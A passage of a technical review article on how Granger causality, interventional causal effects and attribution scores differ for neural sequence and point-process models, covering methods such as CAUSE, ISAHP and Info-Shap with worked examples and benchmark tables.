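# Granger causality and intervention effects in attribution-based explanations of learned sequence models

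## Prediction, intervention and attribution: three different quantities

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next value or event in a series from the past ones. The series might be a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, a user's posts on a social network, or the orders traders place on an exchange. Such networks often predict well, but it is hard to tell from their millions of parameters which past inputs matter. Researchers therefore use attribution methods, which score each input by how much it contributed to one output, relative to a reference input called the baseline.

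Granger causality, intervention effects and attributions are defined separately, though they sometimes coincide in simple systems. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other. An intervention effect is the change in an outcome when someone sets a variable from outside. An attribution describes the network's own arithmetic. If a network that forecasts hospital admissions gives a high attribution score to last week's prescriptions, the score alone does not show that the prescriptions bring on the admissions.

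### Granger causality

The econometrician Clive Granger wanted a definition of causality that economists could test on data, and set one out in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969). It rests on the premise that the future cannot cause the past. Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to the moment before the forecast, and U − Y for the same information without the series Y. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of the error that the best predictor of X makes when it uses U. Then Y causes X if

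σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

In words, forecasts of X get worse when the forecaster loses Y's past but keeps all other information. The result depends heavily on what that other information includes. A barometer's readings help forecast rain, but they would add little for a forecaster who already had every measurement of the atmosphere.

Granger's definitions assume access to U, all the information in the universe, which he called their "one completely unreal aspect". He replaced U with a chosen set D of relevant series. Causality then becomes relative to D, and he warned that if D lacks a series that drives both X and Y, the test can indicate "spurious causality" between them. He also restricted the predictors to linear ones, because the best predictor may be nonlinear in complicated ways. He called the resulting, narrower concept "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".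 In practice, analysts drop some variables from a larger model and check whether it fits the remaining ones less well. The article *Granger causality* notes the drawbacks of this workaround.

Linear predictors suit some data badly. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, pointed out that definitions built on them are inadequate for discrete data, and used conditional independence instead: Y does not cause X if X is independent of past Y, given past X. For a larger set of series, Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, state the condition as

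X_B(t+1) ⊥ past of X_A | past of all the other series, including X_B itself

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". This version is stricter than a comparison of squared errors. Suppose the past of A changes how widely B fluctuates but leaves its mean alone. Then A is a Granger cause of B under the independence definition, and a test of means will miss it. Eichler and Didelez add that a series which does help prediction is only "potentially" causal, since association is not causation.

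Both definitions give a yes or a no. The econometrician John Geweke wanted a matter of degree, and *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) credits him with the distinction between a causality test and a causality measure. His measure, called the Granger gain from here on, is the logarithm of a ratio of prediction-error variances:

Granger gain = ln (error variance without Y's past / error variance with Y's past)

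*State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) describes Granger causality as the gain in predicting X from adding Y's past to X's own. The gain is never negative, because the best predictor cannot do worse with more history. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) notes that for Gaussian processes, Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy, a measure of information flow between series.

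### Intervention effects

Granger's definition does not require intervening on the system, whereas an intervention effect is defined by a change to it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) represents a system as a list of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes and random disturbances. The action do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The causal effect of X on Y, usually written P(Y | do(X = x)), is the distribution of Y that the altered equations produce.

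The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) differs from the probability of Y after an intervention that sets X to x. Galles and Pearl use the example of a garden sprinkler that runs mostly in dry seasons. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just switched it on can infer neither, because switching it on cuts the link between the season and the sprinkler.

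The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example in which Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2 on any day. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana (probability 0.9, against 0.1 without it) and likely to get a migraine (again 0.9 against 0.1). Bananas have no effect on migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way. The observed difference is therefore 0.53, while the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean difference in outcome with and without the supposed cause, is zero.

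For time series, Eichler and Didelez define an intervention as forcing one series to take a value x* at one time t, and its effect as the resulting mean of another series some steps later. They assume that the intervention leaves all earlier values and all other values at time t unchanged, and that it affects the future only through the history of the whole system, including unrecorded series, up to and including the value it sets. They show that in a linear Gaussian process, if the recorded series are enough to identify the effect, meaning that it can be computed from undisturbed data alone, then the effect of setting the series to x* is x* times its coefficient in the best linear predictor. The fit of the predictor gives no evidence on whether the recorded series are enough.

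### Events at irregular times

Prescriptions, posts and trades do not arrive at regular intervals, so "the next value" has no clear meaning for them. The substitute is the conditional intensity: the expected rate of an event type at a given moment, given everything that happened before. Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020), in *CAUSE*, write it for event type k as

λ*_k(t) = lim (Δt → 0) E[ N_k(t + Δt) − N_k(t) | H(t) ] / Δt

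Here N_k(t) counts the events of type k up to time t, and H(t) is the history of all event types before t. If the intensity of hospital admission for a patient is 0.2 per day, the chance of an admission in the next tenth of a day is about 2 per cent. The intensity jumps or decays as events occur. A neural point process is a neural network that takes in the event history and outputs these intensities.

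Granger's idea carries over with little change. Event type k is Granger non-causal for type k′ if, at every moment, the intensity of k′ depends only on the history of types other than k, so adding the history of k would not improve a forecast of k′. Didelez (2007), in *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence*, calls this property local independence and illustrates it with a medical study of menopause and the onset of a particular skin disease. The intensity of the skin disease was higher after menopause than before it, but the intensity of menopause did not depend on whether the woman had already developed the disease. The dependence therefore runs one way, which a correlation between the two dates of onset could not show. The independence is called "local" because it concerns only the immediate future. An event type can be irrelevant to the next instant and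 still matter later through another event.

In some models, Granger causality can be read directly from the parameters. A Hawkes process, which models events that trigger further events, gives each event type a constant base rate, and every past event adds some amount to that rate, following a separate curve for each pair of types. Type k is Granger non-causal for k′ exactly when the curve from k to k′ is zero everywhere. But the effects of past events can only add together, and they can never lower the rate. Zhang and colleagues object that maintenance ought to make a breakdown less likely, and that medicines taken together can do harm that none of them does alone. A neural point process can fit both patterns, but it has no curve for each pair to inspect, so attribution is used to look for Granger causality instead.

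### Integrated gradients

The gradient, the obvious score for an input, measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show that this score fails for a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 has changed the output from 0 to 1.

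Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets travels from the baseline to the actual input. In the flat-topped example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the trip and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5; multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives a score of 1. That is the whole change in the output, and not by luck. IG has a property called completeness:

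Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores of all inputs sum to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG attributes the entire increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched from baseline to actual value, attribute ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG is the only method of its family (those that add up gradients along a single path) that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they admit that preferring one answer over the other in this case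 seems "somewhat subjective".

The formula uses only the function F, the input and the baseline. It does not include how often such an input occurs in the data, the size of the network's errors, or the process that generated the data.

### A worked example

A system with one causal link is enough to pull the quantities apart. Let X be white noise with variance 1, which means that its values are independent of one another, and let

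Y(t) = X(t−1) + noise

Suppose that a network has learned the best predictor of Y(t) from the past of both series. That predictor is simply F = X(t−1).

When the noise variance is 1, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2. Y's own past contains no information about X(t−1), so without X's past Y is unpredictable and the error variance is the full 2. With X's past, only the noise remains, so the error variance is 1 and the Granger gain is ln(2/1) = 0.69. If the noise variance rises to 9, the error variances become 10 and 9, and the gain falls to ln(10/9) = 0.11.

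The intervention effect does not depend on how noisy Y is, since raising X(t−1) by 1 always raises Y(t) by 1. The attribution does not depend on the noise either. The gradient of F with respect to X(t−1) is 1 everywhere, so IG for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1.

| System | Error variance without X's past | Error variance with X's past | Granger gain | Effect on Y(t) of raising X(t−1) by 1 | IG for X(t−1) = 1, baseline 0 |
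|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance 1, persistent X | 1.44 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |

The last row changes X instead of the noise. Each value of X is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh shock, scaled so that the variance of X stays at 1. Y's own past now contains information about X, so leaving X out of the forecast increases the error less. The gain drops to about half of 0.69, although the link from X to Y is unchanged. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives the general formula for linear systems of two series and predictors that look back one step. Its measure is the variance ratio minus one, without the logarithm, and equals c²(1 − ρ²)Var(X)/σ². Here X is the driving series, σ² is the noise variance, ρ is the correlation between the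 two series, and c is the coupling, the only one of these quantities that describes the effect of X on Y.

An attribution therefore does not measure predictive gain, but it may still indicate whether Granger causality is present. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) treats a large gradient as a sign of Granger causality and a near-zero gradient as a sign of its absence, which is correct in all three rows above. The size of the gradient is not a reliable guide to the size of the gain, because a gradient of 1 occurs both with a gain of 0.69 and with a gain one sixth as large. Combining the scores for a whole series into one number also requires averaging their absolute values or squares, because an input of −1 has an IG of −1 and the scores of X average out to zero over a long record.

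The agreement in the table between attribution and intervention effect depends on there being no confounding between X and Y. If X were merely a perfect copy of an unrecorded series that drives Y, the data would look the same, the network would learn the same function and IG would still be 1, but setting X by hand would not change Y.

### Model, data distribution and real system

A causal-sounding claim about a sequence model can be about the trained model, the distribution of the observed data, or the system that produced the data. The trained model is a function from inputs to outputs. The data distribution determines which variables help predict others, and therefore determines Granger causality. The system is represented by the equations that the intervention do(X = x) changes. Attributions are computed on the model, so drawing conclusions from them about the data distribution or the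 system requires further argument.

Which inputs get credit for a prediction can depend on whether the attribution follows the model or the data distribution. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values in two ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the corresponding questions: how would the prediction change if one forced an input to its baseline, and how does the expected prediction change when one observes the input? Body mass index got no credit under the forcing version, since the model does not use it, but got some under the observing version because it correlates with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues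 consider both answers legitimate, the first as true to the model and the second as true to the data. The literature calls the forcing version "interventional", which can mislead, because the intervention is on a number fed to the model. Neither version estimates how much longer anyone would live after losing weight.

A separate test for the real system used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observing version ranked more of the 40 near the top than the forcing version, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. This was an easy case, since every causal gene was among the recorded inputs.

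Two models can also agree on all possible data and get different attributions. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) constructs a series whose second value is always exactly δ times its first, and compares the predictors

f₁ = βx₂ and f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero on the data support, the set of inputs that the process can produce, so no amount of data could favour one predictor over the other. Yet the average IG score of the first value was 0.00 under f₁ and 0.20 under f₃. The gradient of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ, which is not zero. It measures how the output would respond if x₁ changed while x₂ stayed fixed, a change that the process never produces. Granger described a related problem in 1969. When X and a second series are both exact functions of time, either one predicts X perfectly, and he saw no way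 to decide whether the second series was a cause of X.

Using attributions from a model to draw causal conclusions about the system requires information or assumptions that neither the network nor the data supplies. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this requirement explicit by having the integration path follow a causal graph of the inputs, which the user must already have. Most work on sequence models has no such graph, and researchers disagree about how useful the scores are without one. Zhang and colleagues use attributions to recover Granger causality between event types, and regard that as a worthwhile goal in itself. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that under stated assumptions the gradients of a good predictor recover the causal graph of the system. Researchers who equate causal influence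 with the effect of an intervention want an estimate of how the outcome differs with and without the supposed cause, regardless of how much the cause's past improves a forecast. Critics of attribution doubt that the scores reliably describe even the trained model.

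## Position one: attributions reveal Granger causality, and that is enough

Zhang and colleagues look for Granger causality, a weaker notion than "true causality" that rests on predictability. They describe true causality as "deeply philosophical" and note that researchers still argue about its definition. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *TNPAR*, give a more practical reason for the same choice. Testing only whether one sequence predicts another requires weaker assumptions about the causal mechanism, so practitioners often prefer it.

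In some fields, researchers study the predictive structure itself. *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (2025) gives the example of neuroscience, where each neuron is an event type, its spikes are the events, and researchers want to know which neurons are functionally connected. Other uses require more than predictive structure. Liu and colleagues hope to locate the root causes of alarms in telephone networks and to inform advertising strategies. Knowing which alarm tends to come first can narrow an engineer's search, but the success of an advertising campaign depends on what the campaign changes, which cannot be determined from a forecast.

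Zhang and colleagues pursue the weaker goal by fitting a neural point process and then applying an attribution method to it. They call this procedure CAUSE (Causality from AttribUtions on Sequence of Events).

### How CAUSE works

The network processes a sequence one event at a time. For each event, it receives the time since the previous event and a learned vector of 64 numbers that represents the event's type. A gated recurrent unit combines these inputs with its running summary from the previous step to produce a vector h_i, which summarises the history up to event i.

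A second network turns h_i into intensities. Until the next event arrives, the intensity of type k is a weighted sum of fixed curves:

λ*_k(t) = Σ_r α_k,r(h_i) ψ_r(t − t_i)

The ψ_r are bell curves over the time since the last event, and the α_k,r are positive weights that the network computes from h_i. Curves centred later are wider, because Zhang and colleagues expect intensities to vary more smoothly as time passes. With five curves and a maximum of 100 time units, the centres lie at 0, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. The network can change the weights after each event to produce a rate that jumps at once or peaks after a delay.

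Training rewards a high intensity at the moments when events occurred and a low total intensity over the gaps between them. That total is an integral, which many neural point processes have to approximate by random sampling. In CAUSE it is the same weighted sum with an area in place of each curve:

f_k(x_i) = ∫ λ*_k(t) dt from t_i to t_(i+1) = Σ_r α_k,r(h_i) Ψ_r(t_(i+1) − t_i)

where x_i is the history up to event i together with the time of the next event, and Ψ_r(Δ) is the area under ψ_r from 0 to Δ.

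CAUSE also uses this cumulative intensity for attribution, because IG explains a single number and an intensity is a curve over time. The cumulative intensity is the area under that curve, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the expected number of type-k events in the interval.

The baseline keeps every timestamp but replaces each event's type with zeros, so it records when events happened but not what they were. IG gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value, so the timestamps score zero. By completeness, the attributions to the past events' types sum to the difference between f_k at the real history and f_k at the baseline. This comparison differs slightly from Granger's because CAUSE compares each event with an untyped event at the same time instead of removing it from the history.

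To get from single events to types, CAUSE adds up the contributions and divides by the count of the source type:

score(k′ → k) = (total contribution of all k′ events to all later predictions of k) / (number of k′ events)

If 200 prescriptions of a drug together contribute 30 expected admissions, the score from the drug to admissions is 30/200 = 0.15. Dividing by the number of events keeps common event types from getting large scores merely because they are common. The score is negative when events of type k′ mostly lower the intensity of k.

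Training never includes a blank history, so the network's output for one could be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the baseline outputs, which pushes those outputs towards zero. This penalty can distort the scores when events also occur spontaneously. If type k arrives at a constant rate regardless of history, nothing Granger-causes it. But a flexible network can keep the penalty small by outputting the constant rate for real histories and almost zero for blank ones. By completeness, the contributions of the past events then add up to nearly the whole expected count, so at least one type gets a positive score. If all types get a similar spurious amount, their ranking can still be correct, but a true non-cause no longer scores zero.

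Computing the scores directly would take a separate attribution at every event in the data. But the scores use only sums of attributions, and IG is linear, so the attributions for f + g equal the attributions for f plus those for g. CAUSE can therefore add up all the predictions for type k along a sequence and attribute the total once. Predictions from before an event do not depend on it, so they add nothing to its attribution. CAUSE can also process several sequences together, since the gradient with respect to one sequence's inputs involves only that sequence's predictions. With batches of at least 16 sequences and an average length of at least 100 events, this method was more than 1,000 times as fast as the direct computation. On the largest dataset, with 3.4 million events, training and scoring together took less than three hours on a server with two graphics cards.

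### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues built three artificial datasets with known links, one each for excitation, inhibition and synergy. Each has 1,000 sequences and 10 event types. A Hawkes process generated the excitation data. In the inhibition data, event rates rise over time, and each event lowers some of them. The synergy data contain an outcome E with a base rate of 0.01, which rises by 0.03 after a recent event of type C and by 0.1 when both A and B have occurred recently. A or B alone has no effect, and D is a decoy.

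They also used MemeTracker, a record of phrases spreading across websites. The event types are the top 100 sites, and the data cover August and September 2008. Nobody knows the true links between these sites, so as an approximation the researchers counted two sites as linked if one contained hyperlinks to the other.

The comparison included RPPN and three methods based on Hawkes processes. RPPN is a neural point process that derives Granger causality from its attention weights, which set how much each past event counts. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one; random guessing gives 0.5.

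| Dataset | Best Hawkes method | RPPN | CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 0.997 | 0.595 | 0.920 |
| Inhibition | 0.546 | 0.448 | 0.921 |
| Synergy | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.991 |
| MemeTracker | 0.539 | 0.492 | 0.623 |

The results on artificial data support the case for a flexible model. A Hawkes method was nearly perfect on data from a Hawkes process but close to chance when events inhibited one another, while CAUSE's AUC stayed above 0.9 throughout. CAUSE also fitted held-out artificial sequences almost as well as the true generating models, so its lower AUC on the excitation data probably comes more from the scores than from the fit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RPPN did badly because its attention weights are always positive and may not reflect what drives the output.

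The MemeTracker AUC of 0.623 is harder to interpret, because a site can pick up a phrase without linking to the source, and it can link to a site whose posts never help to predict its own. The figure may reflect errors in the scores, in the hyperlink approximation, or both. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.075.

A fifth dataset, of television viewing, had no known links. CAUSE gave positive scores from military, legal, financial and educational programmes to news, and a negative score from advertisements to drama. Zhang and colleagues note that the positive links agree with common sense, but this is weak support, because a reader could probably find a sensible explanation for many other patterns too.

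### When contributions cancel

AUC depends only on whether true links score higher than absent ones. Under Granger's definition, a link is either present or absent, so it also matters what a score of zero means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several senses in which an input can be irrelevant. It is functionally null if the fitted function does not depend on it anywhere. It is conditionally null if the outcome is independent of it given all the other inputs. When the input is the past of a series, this amounts to Granger non-causality. They also distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method targets from the kind a score of zero establishes.

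If the fitted intensity ignores a type everywhere, every gradient for that type is zero and so is its CAUSE score. The converse fails, because contributions have signs and the score averages them. Suppose that a network has learned this function for the expected number of hospital admissions over some period:

f(m, d) = 0.2 − 0.1m + 0.4md

Here m = 1 if the patient takes a certain drug and d = 1 if the patient has a kidney condition. We ignore the baseline penalty and use a baseline of (0, 0).

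| Kidney condition | Expected admissions without the drug | With the drug | IG for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

In patients with the condition, the drug's score is −0.1 plus half of the joint effect of 0.4, or 0.1, because IG splits that effect equally between drug and condition. If half of the doses go to patients with the condition, the drug's average score is zero. Yet knowing whether a patient takes the drug improves the forecast in both groups, so the drug is a Granger cause of admissions.

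Contributions can also cancel over time. If a maintenance visit lowers the rate of breakdowns for one month and raises it the next, its effects on early and late intervals may sum to zero. Taking absolute values before averaging would not fully solve this, because the batching shortcut has already merged each event's contributions to different intervals.

An alternative to averaging is to report each contribution separately. *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (2025) reports a signed contribution from each past event to each later one. In one example, the most recent calls strongly raised the intensity of a response. These separate contributions distinguish excitation from inhibition, but they do not by themselves establish whether one event type Granger-causes another.

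### Instance-level Granger causality

Wu, Idé and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes*, want to know which individual events matter. A doctor, for example, may care less about which kinds of event generally precede a symptom than about which events in a patient's history led to it. Wu and colleagues object that the CAUSE score is not clearly related to Granger causality, because Zhang and colleagues define it separately from the likelihood used to train the network.

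Their model, ISAHP, builds the contributions into the intensity. Like a Hawkes process, it adds a term for each past event, but the size of the term depends on the two individual events as well as on their types:

λ(x | H) = μ(x | H) + Σ_j α(x, x_j) φ(t − t_j)

Here x is the event whose rate the model predicts, x_j is a past event, φ describes how the influence fades, and H is the history. The model computes the strength of the influence, α(x, x_j), with self-attention, the mechanism transformer networks use to weigh the elements of a sequence against one another. Averaging α over all pairs of events of two types gives a score for that pair of types, with no separate attribution step.

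Since α is always positive, nothing can cancel in the average. For the same reason, no past event can lower the rate through its own term, a restriction that Zhang and colleagues criticised in Hawkes processes. Inhibition can only enter through the background rate μ, which in ISAHP also depends on the history. An event with a small α may therefore still influence the rate through μ. Wu and colleagues accept that μ absorbs some of the interactions in aggregate. They argue that regularised training leaves the individual effects in α, although the formula itself does not ensure this.

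Wu and colleagues tested ISAHP on smaller versions of two of the 2020 datasets. On synergy data with 16,101 events instead of the original 178,338, ISAHP reached an AUC of 0.967, a simple Hawkes model 0.885, and CAUSE 0.761. On MemeTracker with 25 sites, ISAHP scored 0.835 and CAUSE 0.739. CAUSE had scored 0.991 on the original synergy data, so its fall to 0.761 suggests that it needs a lot of data, although Wu and colleagues ran and tuned it themselves as a competitor to their own method. They did not use the inhibition data, on which a positive α would probably have been a handicap.

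They also checked the contributions of single events. In the synergy data, event types 0 and 1 together make type 3 more likely. ISAHP gave a type-0 event between 1.15 and 1.25 times as much influence when the next event was type 1 as when it was another type. This ratio was about 1 for an earlier attention-based model and is 1 by design for the Hawkes models. According to Zhang and colleagues' description of the data, one member of the pair has no effect without the other, so a perfect method would produce a far larger ratio. The test did not include CAUSE.

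### Comparing prediction errors

Another way to avoid cancellation is to compare forecast errors, as Granger did. *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality* (Sultan and Ombao, 2025) does this for regular time series. Earlier work usually trained a separate network for each series, with a penalty that shrank the weights of unnecessary inputs to zero. Sultan and Ombao train one network to predict all the series together. To test whether series i Granger-causes series j, they run the network on test data with the full past and again with the past of i set to zero, and compare the errors for j.

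They repeat the comparison many times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's hidden units. Both runs in a pair use the same units, so they differ only in whether series i is included. The share of pairs in which the error is larger without i indicates how strongly the network supports a link from i to j.

Errors cannot cancel the way signed contributions do. In the drug example, a network that ignores the drug predicts 0.2 admissions for everyone. Among patients who take the drug, the expected number is 0.1 for those without the kidney condition and 0.5 for those with it, so ignoring the drug increases the squared error by 0.01 and 0.09 respectively.

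But Granger's definition compares the best predictor that uses a series with the best predictor that doesn't, whereas this method compares a single network's forecasts before and after an input is removed. If two series are near-duplicates and the network relies on one of them, removing that one damages the forecast and makes it look like a cause, although a network trained without it would have used the duplicate and done almost as well. Blanking random input series during training, which Sultan and Ombao also try, should reduce the problem because the network learns to forecast with some series missing. On artificial linear data, they found that the network could recover the links without blanking.

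Their first tests used three series and 1,000 time points. The AUC was 1.00 when one series drove two others and when two series drove a third. For a chain, in which A drives B and B drives C, it averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets. They then applied the method to 20 seconds of brain recordings from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy people. The method found links from frontal to temporal and central regions in the healthy group but not in the Alzheimer's group. Because the groups were so small and there was no known network to compare against, this difference is a hypothesis for further study.

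### Info-Shap

Other methods for regular time series rely on the size of gradients. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024), for example, adds a training penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of every output with respect to every input, so that unnecessary gradients shrink. Yang, Zhu and colleagues object in *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality* (2026) that such local measures extract only part of what a network has learned. They propose Info-Shap, a score based on Shapley values, and prove that it is zero exactly when Granger causality is absent. They also use the score as a penalty during training to suppress spurious links.

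Roudane (2026), in *shapneurgc*, an independent implementation, gives the formula as

Info-Shap(j → i) = E[J_ij²] + ½ Σ_(k≠j) E|J_ij J_ik|

J_ij is the gradient of the prediction for series i with respect to input j, and E is the average over the data. The sum runs over the other inputs k, and the factor of one half appears because each interaction term is split equally between the two inputs in the pair. Computing Shapley values usually requires evaluating every subset of the inputs, but here only single inputs and pairs matter, so the calculation reduces to this short expression.

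Every term contains J_ij, so if the prediction never responds to input j, the score is zero. No term can be negative, so nothing cancels, and the score is zero only if J_ij is zero throughout the data. If we treat the drug example as a smooth function and average over patients who take the drug, the gradient for the drug is −0.1 without the kidney condition and 0.3 with it. The squared gradients average 0.05 and the interaction with the condition adds 0.04, which gives an Info-Shap of 0.09, whereas CAUSE's averaging gave zero.

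The average squared gradient, E[J_ij²], would give the same guarantee on its own, as would the average absolute gradient, since each is zero only if the gradient is zero throughout the data. The interaction terms affect the size of a link's score and its rank, but not whether the score is zero.

A zero gradient is equivalent to Granger non-causality only if the network has learned the true relationship and its inputs can vary separately, which they could not in the previous section's constructed series.

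The prediction target also matters. Many networks predict only the mean of the next value. *Mask2Cause* (2026) proves that, if the noise is additive and independent of the history, the past of a series drops out of such a predictor exactly when it carries no extra information. Without that condition, the network can miss a series that changes only the variance of another, just as a test of means does. Neural point processes are not limited in the same way, because their conditional intensities determine the whole distribution of future events. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) interprets gradients more cautiously, as the "neural Granger sensitivity" of the fitted predictor.

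The official code, *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality (SRNGC)*, covers two kinds of artificial series and three sets of benchmark data. Roudane tested his own version on the artificial kinds and found that Info-Shap had only a small advantage over average absolute gradients. On linear data with ten series and 1,000 time points, the AUC was 0.995 for Info-Shap and 0.988 for the gradients. On Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic system, the AUCs were 0.722 and 0.719 with weak chaos, and 0.988 and 0.981 with strong chaos. With three runs per setting, differences of this size could be due to chance. A faster approximation of the Info-Shap penalty lowered the AUC under strong chaos to 0.744, so how the penalty was computed mattered far more than which score was used.

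Gradients in a trained network are almost never exactly zero, so a user still has to decide how large a score must be to count as a link. To set this threshold, Roudane tested the knockoff filter from the original method, which adds a decoy copy of each series and keeps the links that score clearly higher than their decoys. On linear data with 100 possible links, 30 of them real, the filter accepted all 100, although he had set it to allow 10 per cent false links. Irrelevant series often correlate with relevant ones and so receive some attribution, whereas the decoys have no relation to the target. Refitting the network on 30 subsamples and keeping the links that appeared in at least 70 per cent of them worked much better, selecting 29 links, of which 28 were real.

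Even a reliable link shows only that one variable helps predict another. *Uncovering Causal Relation Shifts in Event Sequences under Out-of-Domain Interventions* (2025) describes CAUSE as measuring "prediction improvement rather than true pairwise causality". Roudane gives a similar warning based on ten monthly US economic series from 1960 to 2026. The link from the ten-year Treasury yield to the Federal Reserve's policy rate appeared in all 20 subsamples, while the link from the policy rate to real economic activity appeared in none. Bond yields may lead the policy rate because investors anticipate the central bank's decisions. Forecasters can use the link whatever explains it, but it does not show what the Federal Reserve would do if yields rose for some other reason.

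## Position two: under stated assumptions, a good predictor contains the causal graph

The second position holds that when the record contains every relevant cause, the graph of Granger causes is also the causal graph, because a series that still improves the forecast after the forecaster has used all the others must itself be a cause. For example, if bond yields predict the policy rate because investors anticipate it, yields should stop improving the forecast once the data include whatever investors base their expectations on. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this claim for numerical series and recover the graph from a transformer's gradients. Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, does something similar for sequences of events, without gradients, and calls every large next-token model "for free, a causal discovery engine".

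### Theorem 1

Wang and colleagues assume that the system produces each value of series i by an equation:

X_i(t) = f_i(parents of X_i(t), U(t), N_i(t))

The parents are the past values, from any recorded series, that appear in the equation. U(t) stands for unrecorded influences and N_i(t) for random noise that is independent of the past. The function f_i can have almost any shape. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the value it helps to determine, marked with the time lag between them. The theorem needs four assumptions about this system:

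- Conditional exogeneity: for someone who knows the parents' values, the other past values carry no information about the unrecorded influences. A system without hidden common causes meets this condition, but so do some systems that have them.
- No same-time effects: every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- A long enough window: the past values given to the predictor include all the parents.
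- Faithfulness: every parent leaves a trace in the distribution of the data, and no exact coincidence hides it.

Now let p be the true probability density of the next value given the recorded past, and define

H = E[ (∂ log p(X_i(t) | past) / ∂x_j(t − ℓ))² ]

H is the expected squared gradient of the log density with respect to the value of series j at lag ℓ. By Theorem 1, the graph has an arrow from series j to series i at lag ℓ exactly when H is greater than zero. Because H uses the whole density, it also detects a series that changes only the variance of another.

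The first step of the proof concerns only the data distribution. If H is zero, the gradient is zero throughout the data, so the density of the next value does not change with the input. The next value is then independent of that input given all the others, which is the strict form of Granger non-causality.

The second step connects H to the causal graph. An input that is not a parent does not appear in the equation for the next value, and by conditional exogeneity it adds no information about the unrecorded influences in that equation. Given the parents, it therefore cannot help predict the next value, so H is zero. If an input is a parent, faithfulness guarantees that the next value depends on it in the data, so H is positive.

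Faithfulness rules out cases such as Y(t) being a symmetric noise term multiplied by the sign of X(t−1). Switching the sign of X always flips Y, but the distribution of Y is the same whatever X is, so no predictor could detect the link. Wang and colleagues regard such cases as negligible because almost any small change to the system would make the distribution of Y depend on X. They credit the econometricians Halbert White and Xun Lu with the closest earlier result, from 2010, which equates Granger and structural non-causality under conditional exogeneity but allows for these undetectable causes.

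The appendix also requires the data support to fill a box, so that each input can vary while the others stay fixed. This excludes the earlier example of two equally good predictors with different gradients.

### From the theorem to a trained network

No one has the true density p, so Wang and colleagues make three substitutions. They first assume Gaussian noise with a constant variance σ², in which case

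H = G/σ², where G = E[ (∂f/∂x_j(t − ℓ))² ]

and f is the best forecast of the mean. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates f, so its gradients can replace those of the log density. The price is that the method can again miss a series that affects only the variance.

They then replace plain gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output's score backwards through the network layer by layer. Their version gives each input a relevance equal to its value multiplied by a modified gradient. They use the average absolute relevance over the data as a proxy for G.

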